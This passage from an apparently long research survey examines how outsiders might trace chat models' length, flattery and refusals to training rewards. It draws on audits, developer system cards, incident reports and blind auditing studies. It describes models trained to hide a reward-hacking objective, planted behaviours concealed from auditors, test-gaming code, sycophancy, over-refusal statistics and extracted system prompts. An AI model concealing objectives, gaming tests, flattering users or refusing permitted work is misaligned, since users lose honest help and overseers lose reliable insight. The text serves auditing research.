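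Researchers could test this by running YapBench and an over-refusal benchmark on the same public checkpoints, but the SFT model would be a better starting point than the pretrained one. When Yang and colleagues gave pretrained models the ELEPHANT prompts, only 15 to 48 per cent of the answers were both coherent and relevant. Many of the others repeated themselves or invented further turns of the conversation. Researchers would learn little about whether the finished model is too wordy by counting the words in such answers.

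## Surveys of deployed models, across developers and over time

Developers rarely publish the intermediate checkpoints of commercial models, so outside auditors usually have to compare one finished product on two dates, or several on the same prompts. Such surveys have found large differences in length, flattery and refusals. These differences are hard to trace to a reward term, partly because a finished product contains much more than the trained model.

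### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison over time is now three years old, but few others cover both length and refusals. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions through its API. GPT-4 changed the most:

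| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions, with a jailbreak | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Mean length on sensitive questions (characters) | over 600 | about 140 |
| Mean length on prime-number questions (characters) | 638 | 4 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. A chat model isn't supposed to answer the 100 sensitive questions, so refusing them wasn't over-refusal. The 1,506 opinion questions came from ordinary public polls. In one example, the June version declined to say whether the United States would become less important in the world, on the grounds that as an AI it had no personal opinions.

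Chen and colleagues think OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. Another possibility is that OpenAI gave safety more weight in training. If that favoured refusing every request equally, the log-odds of refusal should have risen by the same amount on every kind of question. When everything except a direct answer is counted as a refusal, the log-odds rose by 1.6 on the sensitive questions and 2.1 on the jailbroken versions, a difference that could be due to chance with only 100 questions. They rose by 5.0 on the opinion questions, so OpenAI probably changed something specific to opinions, perhaps by adding a new rule or new example answers.

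GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction over the same three months, so whatever OpenAI did, it didn't affect both models the same way. GPT-3.5 went from answering 2 per cent of the sensitive questions to answering 8 per cent, and its answers to the prime-number questions became 22 per cent longer.

GPT-4's answers got shorter for several reasons. On the sensitive questions, the March version explained its refusals in a paragraph, while the June version often just apologised. The June version also answered fewer of these questions, but that can't account for the shorter average, because refusals of constant length would have had to be about zero characters long to produce both versions' averages. On the prime-number questions, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the June version gave only a yes or no. Its answers to coding questions were 20 per cent longer than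 the March version's. Much of the overall drop came from a failure to follow instructions, though an auditor who averaged over all the tasks might have suspected a length penalty.

Many readers took Chen and colleagues' results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers fine-tune it regularly and cheaply, and this can change its behaviour a lot. They added that Chen and colleagues had checked whether the model's code ran exactly as delivered, but not whether it was correct. Chen and colleagues' paper now includes that check. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around them. With the extra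 text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52 to 70 per cent.

The prime-number test had a similar flaw. It originally contained only primes, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The current paper uses equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84 to 51 per cent. The two results are probably compatible, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, and the March version was good at identifying easy ones, such as numbers divisible by 2 or 5.

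Their objection doesn't rule out using such comparisons to study training, because length, flattery and refusals are behaviours. If pretraining stayed the same between two versions, any change in behaviour must come from later training or from the product around the model. But later training includes data as well as rewards, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that one version may have seen more questions about primes during fine-tuning, and the other more about composites.

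### How much answers drift from day to day

Comparing a model's answers on two dates requires an estimate of how much they vary without any update. Chen and colleagues found that 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers to poll questions changed between March and June. Between two runs of the same version, only 2.8 per cent of answers changed for March and 7.0 per cent for June, so most of the difference between the months came from the change of version.

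*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) applies this idea to a daily series. In the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, the researchers repeatedly had chatbots score political actions and proposals, with two runs of each model. They define drift over $d$ days as the absolute difference between scores given $d$ days apart, averaged over all pairs of runs. Random variation between runs makes drift positive even when nothing has changed, so how much drift grows with $d$ is more informative than its level.

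Between 1 and 25 days, average drift on presidential actions grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for most models. Mistral's reached 1.0 because the system behind it had changed. Some individual actions drifted further than the averages. For most models, a quarter of them had drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points after 25 days.

The series didn't cover length, flattery or refusals, but an auditor could measure them the same way, by running a fixed set of prompts twice a day. The auditor could tell from a sudden jump when the product changed and, if they had kept the earlier answers, how large the change was, but not whether the developer had changed a reward, a system prompt or the whole model.

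### Refusals and flattery across developers

Al Hasan and Biswas avoided most product changes by running 21 open models on their own hardware, where no company's filter could intercept a prompt. They always took the most probable next token so that others could reproduce the answers. They collected over 7.1 million answers using OR-Bench, XSTest and two benchmarks about demographic groups, ToxiGen and BOLD.

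They conclude that refusal habits are stable within a model family, and that post-training therefore shapes them more than architecture or size does. Their own results support this better for Qwen than for Llama:

| Harmless requests refused | OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 17.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
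| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6% | 32.3% | 11.1% |

On OR-Bench, the newest Llama refused as rarely as DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of the audit's main examples of a permissive model. With so few generations per family, the difference between families wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals). An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that one Llama model represents the others.

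The choice of benchmark can also reverse a ranking. Airavata refused nine times as many harmless requests as Teuken on OR-Bench, but on XSTest Teuken refused seven times as many as Airavata. The models must also differ in which kinds of wording they treat as dangerous, because a single "safety weight" for each model can't explain the reversal.

On OR-Bench, refusals of harmless requests fell from 11.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B to 3.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Meta may have given safety less weight in training, or the newer model may be better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. If Meta had only reduced the reward for refusing any request, a drop this large should have come with a rise in unsafe answers to harmful requests, from 0.3 to about 1 per cent. The audit found 0.46 per cent, plus or minus 0.52, so 1 per cent is right at the edge of the interval. These rates are too close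 to zero for the benchmark to distinguish the two explanations.

The choice of judge affects measured rates of unsafe answers more than measured rates of over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every answer. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their unsafe-answer rates had a correlation of only 0.36. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe-answer rate was 0.11 per cent with one judge and 1.12 per cent with the other. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that a model refuses too much, but much less confident about whether the extra refusals made it safer.

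Models from different developers also differ widely in flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from five developers the same prompts without any user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. The rate also depends on the user. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of prompts from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent from those who seemed most open to it. A survey with many stubborn users would therefore make every model look worse, even if there were no difference in training.

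### Same specification, different behaviour

Some developers publish a specification for their models, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used random pairs of values to generate over 410,000 requests that made a model choose between two reasonable values, and sent them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

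For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). It then matched each of the twelve models' answers to a point on the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values had the larger deviation. They counted a deviation of 1.5 or more as high, which means that at least two models were 3 or more points apart.

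Zhang and colleagues found clear differences between developers. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. They say these patterns could come from pretraining data, alignment data or the developers' specifications, and their method can't separate the three.

Disagreements among one company's models are more informative. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains them to follow the same published specification, yet they disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, not counting near-duplicates. In a sample of 1,000 of these requests, judges found that all five answers complied with the specification in 17.9 per cent of cases. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe. The same stated goals can therefore produce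 different refusals, so a difference between two products doesn't prove that their developers wanted different things.

The refusal rates in this study come from requests chosen because models disagreed about them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10 per cent of these, but that is weak evidence of how often it refuses ordinary requests. Any two of the three judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time on whether an answer complied with the specification.

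### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and is also more helpful on legitimate ones. It is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add unnecessary and judgemental caveats. Giving safety less weight in training is a poor explanation for this, since unsafe answers and needless refusals both fell. OpenAI more likely made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or better at answering safely without refusing, which is the aim of safe completions.

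Anthropic's cards show more mixed results. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Sonnet 5 flatters much less than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it more often refuses both malicious and harmless cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A stricter threshold for such requests would explain the increase, and could come from either a heavier safety weight or the data.

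The percentages in such cards can be tiny, but small changes in them can still reflect a real change in training. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of benign requests, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1. Few users would notice the difference, but in log-odds it is as large as an increase from 10 to 16 per cent.

Comparing different cards is much less useful. Anthropic's 0.23 per cent and the 11.1 per cent that Al Hasan and Biswas measured for Llama-3-8B come from different prompts, so their ratio has no clear meaning. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates don't represent average use. It also warns against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Comparisons are sound only between models that a developer tested together,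 under the same conditions, for one card.

A card can also describe a different system from the one people use. OpenAI ran these safety tests without the safeguards that surround the deployed model. This helps show what training did, but users may get refusals that the tests didn't count.

### Between the model and the user

Several layers of a finished product can change length, flattery or refusals without any change to a reward.

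The system prompt is the simplest reason a model may behave differently in an app than through the API. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it saw worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app, and planned to address it through training in later models. People who use the model through the API with their own system prompt don't necessarily get that correction. An auditor can send the same requests to the app and to the API with no system prompt, then compare the responses. If the developer has published the app's prompt, adding it to the API requests should remove the difference, unless something else is also responsible.

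Safety filters produce refusals that look like the model's own. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more requests about biology, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology, than about other topics. They attribute this to a separate classifier that Anthropic had deployed with the model to block dangerous biological content. Claude 4 Sonnet was a useful comparison because it didn't have that classifier. Without a comparison model, an auditor can repeat a refused request twenty times. An identical message every time, or an answer that stops abruptly partway through, suggests a filter. Refusals that vary in wording and give reasons are more likely to come from the model. Neither sign is conclusive, since a model can also learn a stock refusal.

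The product may also adjust to the person using it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and to apply stricter limits for users believed to be under 18. An auditor who sends hundreds of alarming prompts from one account might therefore be flagged and then measure the stricter behaviour. Auditors could detect such a change by spreading the test over several accounts and sending some of the harmless prompts both before and after the harmful ones.

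Routing means that different models answer under one product name. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025, a router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. A change in the router's rules could change average answer length even if both models stayed the same. If one model averages 80 words and the other 400, raising the second model's share of messages from 10 to 30 per cent raises the overall average from 112 to 176. An auditor who plots the lengths would see two clusters whose sizes had changed, rather than one cluster that had moved. Many APIs let users request a fixed version of a model by name, which avoids most of this problem.

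Memory and long conversations mainly affect flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested both user profiles and conversations of 32,000 tokens. Without a profile, a conversation containing personal details raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the details belonged to someone else. A conversation of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points. An auditor should therefore test first with memory off and an empty conversation, then again after a personal conversation and after a technical one of equal length. The technical conversation controls for length, so any remaining difference comes from the personal content.

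Reasoning settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused more benign requests when its extended thinking was on. A product that starts turning on reasoning by default could therefore appear to have become more cautious. Researchers can check for this by running the same prompts at every available setting and comparing two versions only at matching settings.

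Limits on length can distort a measurement in either direction. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 wrote much longer working on one mathematics task in June 2023 than in March, and sometimes reached the maximum length before giving an answer. A lower limit would make a wordy model look concise. To check for this, an auditor can look for answers that break off mid-sentence and an unusual number of answers at exactly the same length.

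### From a difference to a reward term

Measuring the app and the API on both dates goes some way towards separating the product from the model. Suppose an auditor finds these refusal rates on harmless requests (the numbers are invented):

| | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| App | 6% | 14% |
| API, no system prompt | 5% | 6% |

The app's rate rose by 8 points and the API's by only 1, so most of the change came from something specific to the app. A new system prompt or a router would be a likely cause, and the auditor would have little reason to suspect the training reward. If the API's rate had also risen to 13 per cent, the auditor would suspect the model or a filter that covers both.

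Even then, the cause could be different safety data or a weaker reward for helpfulness, as in the refusal experiments, rather than a heavier safety weight. Two versions of one product may at least share a starting model, but models from different developers usually start from different pretrained models and learn from different example answers. A difference between two developers' models is therefore very weak evidence about the weights on their reward terms.

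Surveys are more useful for ruling out explanations, as with GPT-4's refusals to answer poll questions. Identifying the cause requires a record of what the developer changed.

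## Case reports: incidents whose cause the developer later disclosed

Developers occasionally publish part of such a record after users complain about a model. We can then compare what outsiders concluded from the model's behaviour with the cause the developer later named.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it began praising almost any idea a user put forward. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days:

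| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to ChatGPT users |
| 27 April | Changed the system prompt late at night to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published a short explanation |
| 2 May | Published a much fuller one |

Outsiders first blamed the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the system message used at launch had unintended effects, but that the company had "found an antidote". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, then published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted from ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), the old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to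 engage "warmly yet honestly".

OpenAI later attributed the flattery mainly to training, although the evidence that the old prompt caused it had looked good. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that the update had changed the model as well as the prompt. A new instruction can suppress a habit the model learned in training, so an improvement after the prompt change didn't show that the old prompt was the cause. Testing that would have required running both prompts on both versions of the model, and ChatGPT users lost the updated version in the rollback.

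OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the common reading that flattery comes from a reward for user approval. Three days later, OpenAI gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

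OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, or explain how the primary signal had weakened. Rescaling could have weakened it. If the training algorithm divides the summed reward by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, adding a second, independent signal with the same spread reduces the first signal's influence to about 71 per cent of what it was, even if nobody changes its weight.

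An auditor who blamed the flattery on a reward for user approval would therefore have been partly right. But the auditor couldn't have learned from the flattery alone that a counterweight had also weakened, or that memory and fresher data might have contributed. The earlier four-causes example treats a weakened counterweight as a separate cause. OpenAI also didn't publish flattery rates, answer lengths or refusal rates for the two versions, so outsiders can't check its explanation against the patterns that theory predicts.

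The thumbs-up signal may also explain only part of the flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, before the update, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with flattery.

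OpenAI's tests hadn't revealed the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed test sets, generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked flattery. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. But these tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so they partly measured what the new signal had rewarded, and a model that had learned to flatter could do well on them.

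Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response instead, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag flattery. The Decoder's summary contradicts this, saying that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because users in the A/B tests came back more often.

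### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's models also developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. This is none of the three behaviours, but OpenAI's investigation is the fullest public account of how a developer traced a countable habit to a reward term. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes five main steps:

| Step | Result | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
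| Count the words before and after the launch of GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" up 175%, "gremlin" up 52% | Yes, with enough answers |
| Compare ChatGPT's personality settings | "Nerdy" gave 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions | Yes, though not the shares of real traffic |
| Compare reward scores for training answers with and without the words | The Nerdy reward favoured the words in 76.2% of datasets | No |
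| Follow the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both | No |
| Search the SFT data for GPT-5.5 | Many examples contained the words | No |

The investigation began after GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included. An outsider could also have counted the word. OpenAI doesn't say how common it was, but if it originally appeared in 1 answer in 10,000, an outsider would have needed roughly 50,000 answers from each version to be reasonably sure of a 175 per cent rise.

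Comparing the personality settings is much easier. By OpenAI's figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often on average as responses in the other settings. An outsider could have found this difference by sending the same prompts in each setting.

The clustering alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, however, because the Nerdy setting used a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness. A model might mention goblins simply because it was following that instruction. An outsider could have tested this by giving the same instruction to an older model through the API. If the older model mentioned goblins much less, the difference probably came from the newer model's training. The test wouldn't have shown whether the newer model learned the habit from a reward or from example answers.

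OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the reward scores of answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher than answers without them.

The 76.2 per cent figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured the goblin words, not the size of the advantage. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but that percentage requires at least 21. With exactly 21, a reward equally likely to favour or disfavour the words in each dataset would favour them in 16 or more about once in 75 audits. This is decent evidence, though weaker if OpenAI examined many reward signals and picked the most striking one.

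The comparison also doesn't show that the reward was for the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. By the covariance theorem, that alone would make goblins more common. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answers again, but it doesn't report such a test.

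OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins more often without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented figures, if they doubled from 50 to 100 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 1 to 2 without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training to other settings. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained a model without the Nerdy reward and found that goblin mentions stayed rare everywhere.

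The habit could have spread further through imitation, because OpenAI used some of the answers that its models wrote during reinforcement learning as SFT data. In GPT-5.5's SFT data, OpenAI found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins and gremlins. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a simple word count would have produced some false alarms.

An auditor who tested only GPT-5.5 would have had a much harder task, because they could have measured precisely how often it mentioned goblins but could not have seen the Nerdy personality, which pointed to the cause. OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and never offered it with GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses left out.

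Goblin mentions are also unusually easy to trace to a cause. The word is rare, few reward terms would favour it, and one personality setting produced most of the mentions. Length, flattery and refusals are harder to trace because several reward terms can plausibly affect each of them, and the behaviour usually isn't confined to one setting.

This case isn't clearly one of dominance either. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, so the reward measured something unintended. Reducing the reward's weight would have weakened the habit, but also the playful style OpenAI wanted. OpenAI instead removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the training data.

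### Length: Llama 4 and Claude Code

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available chat model. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, the voting site previously called Chatbot Arena. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", and testers soon noticed that the model performed differently on other platforms.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It ranked second on the ordinary leaderboard but fifth with style control. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, had introduced style control to separate a model's strength from its presentation. It predicts each vote from the two models'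 strengths and from differences in answer length, headers and lists. The corrected AlpacaEval score similarly adjusts for length.

The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The experimental version still ranked fifth with style control, which adjusted for length, headers and lists, so those features probably don't account for the whole gap. The experimental version's tone and emoticons, which style control didn't include, may have helped too.

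Outsiders concluded that Meta had tuned the model to win votes. LMArena agreed, and said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta itself disclosed less. When The Verge asked about the model, Meta described it as a chat-optimised version and said that the company experiments with different versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) calls this reply somewhat evasive.

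In its announcement, Meta says it trained Maverick with light SFT, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO to deal with remaining problems in response quality. It doesn't mention answer length or explain how the experimental version's training differed. Given the training experiments on length, a preference reward is a plausible cause of the long answers, but training on long example answers could have had the same effect. The case therefore supports a link between long answers and tuning for chat, but not a link to any particular reward term.

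Anthropic disclosed much more about a 2026 case in which a product change shortened answers. For weeks, users had complained that Claude Code was getting worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool calls to 25 words.

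Anthropic introduced the word limits because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was much wordier than its predecessor. It had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. Later, it removed the lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found in one of them that the limits had reduced performance by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the limits on 20 April.

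As Willison (2026) put it, "the models themselves were not to blame" for the shorter answers and worse code. An auditor who saw only those symptoms might well have wrongly suspected a length penalty in training, since Lamparth and colleagues' penalty also produced shorter answers and lower accuracy. Comparing Claude Code with the API would have pointed to the product as the cause, because none of the three changes affected the API.

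The auditor would still have found it hard to match each symptom to its cause. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

Anthropic says it used training, prompts and changes to the interface to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it doesn't say what made the model wordy. An auditor who found answers of moderate length in Claude Code couldn't have known that the model tended to write much more, or that Anthropic had tried to counteract this in three ways.

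### Refusals: Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people, which some considered racist. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launch and published its explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

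Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in that explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

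If Google's account is correct, outsiders who attributed the strange images and the refusals to a single policy would have been wrong. An auditor could have tested the refusals separately by sending requests that differed only in the group named. Raghavan's examples of requests that should work include a Black teacher in a classroom and a white veterinarian with a dog. If Gemini refused mainly when the prompt included the word "white", a general increase in caution wouldn't be enough to explain the refusals, because it should affect both versions of a request.

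The paired requests wouldn't have shown where the refusals came from. Raghavan says only that Google "tuned" the feature, which could refer to rewards, example images or instructions. The feature also used a separate image model, Imagen 2, and he doesn't say which part of the system had become too cautious. Google confirmed that the refusals were unintended, but not that a safety reward caused them. Because the case is about images, it is weaker evidence about refusals in written answers.

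Meta says that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. It presents the fall as part of an effort to reduce political bias and make Llama willing to address different viewpoints, but doesn't say whether it changed a reward or the training data to achieve this. An auditor might instead have attributed the fall to less weight on safety in training.

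### Few cases, mostly explained by the developers

Only the GPT-4o and goblin reports trace a behaviour to a named reward signal, and OpenAI wrote both. Two cases are too few to estimate how often we would be correct in inferring a reward from behaviour. Both cases also began with behaviour that had become noticeable. If a developer adds a reward for user approval and flattery doesn't increase, there is no incident to explain and probably no report.

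Outsiders can check very little of what the developers say. OpenAI didn't release the reward signals, training answers or intermediate checkpoints behind either report. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the instruction it had added to suppress mentions of goblins. Users can run it to test whether GPT-5.5 still has the habit, but not whether the Nerdy reward caused it.

A developer also has an interest in which cause it names. A technical fault may be less embarrassing than a decision to ignore a warning, although OpenAI also admitted to a bad release decision. The conflicting accounts of what its testers said about GPT-4o show why a developer's report shouldn't be the only source, even when it is unusually frank.

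When a developer doesn't explain an incident, there is usually no record of its cause, and this could bias the evidence considerably. Suppose that flattery rises noticeably in 100 model updates, 30 times because of a reward for user approval and 70 times for other reasons. If developers explain half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public sees 15 cases that involve an approval reward and 7 that don't. The common reading, that a rise in flattery comes from an approval reward, would then appear to be right 68 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. The bias could also go the other way if developers are more willing to admit to a faulty system prompt than to a badly chosen reward.

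## Blind tests: recovering a known training objective from a model's answers

Researchers can train a model for a purpose they choose, then see whether someone who doesn't know the purpose can work it out. This way, they don't have to wait for a developer to disclose what caused a model's behaviour. In most of these tests, an auditor tries to name a planted behaviour. In others, researchers use mathematical methods to reconstruct the reward or to estimate how a model balances honesty against kindness.

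### Finding a planted behaviour

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that its training had described but never rewarded, so an auditor who inferred a separate reward for each habit would have been wrong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could also be due to a lack of skill or luck.

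Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or deferring to users even when they were wrong.

Half the models learned their behaviour by imitating 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model behaved that way. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used SFT or KTO to train them not to.

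The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted it as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. They ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
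| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers that had to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table needs access to the model's internals. Four internal tools not listed there did better than that one, but none did as well as the three best text-only tools. On average, internal tools helped with just one of the four training set-ups, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent.

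The agent often failed to use what it saw, so this doesn't show that internal access is useless. For instance, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An internal tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The human teams with weights and training data had done much better on their model.

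The text-only tools may work less well outside these tests. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents that described the planted behaviour, where it raised success to more than 80 per cent, probably because the models produced more text like those documents. Another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic when it had to write the user's messages. In both cases the agent was recovering traces of the training data. A model trained on a reward may never have seen a description of that reward, and many commercial chat services don't let customers bypass the conversation format.

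The hardest models were trained on conversations and then with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Open flattery was easy to find by chatting, but the agent found deference in only 17 of 64 investigations without an extra tool. With the conversation summaries, it found deference in 41. One group of models became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery even though the summaries described it directly.

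An audit could also fail because the model barely showed its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven of the 13 showed their planted behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did.

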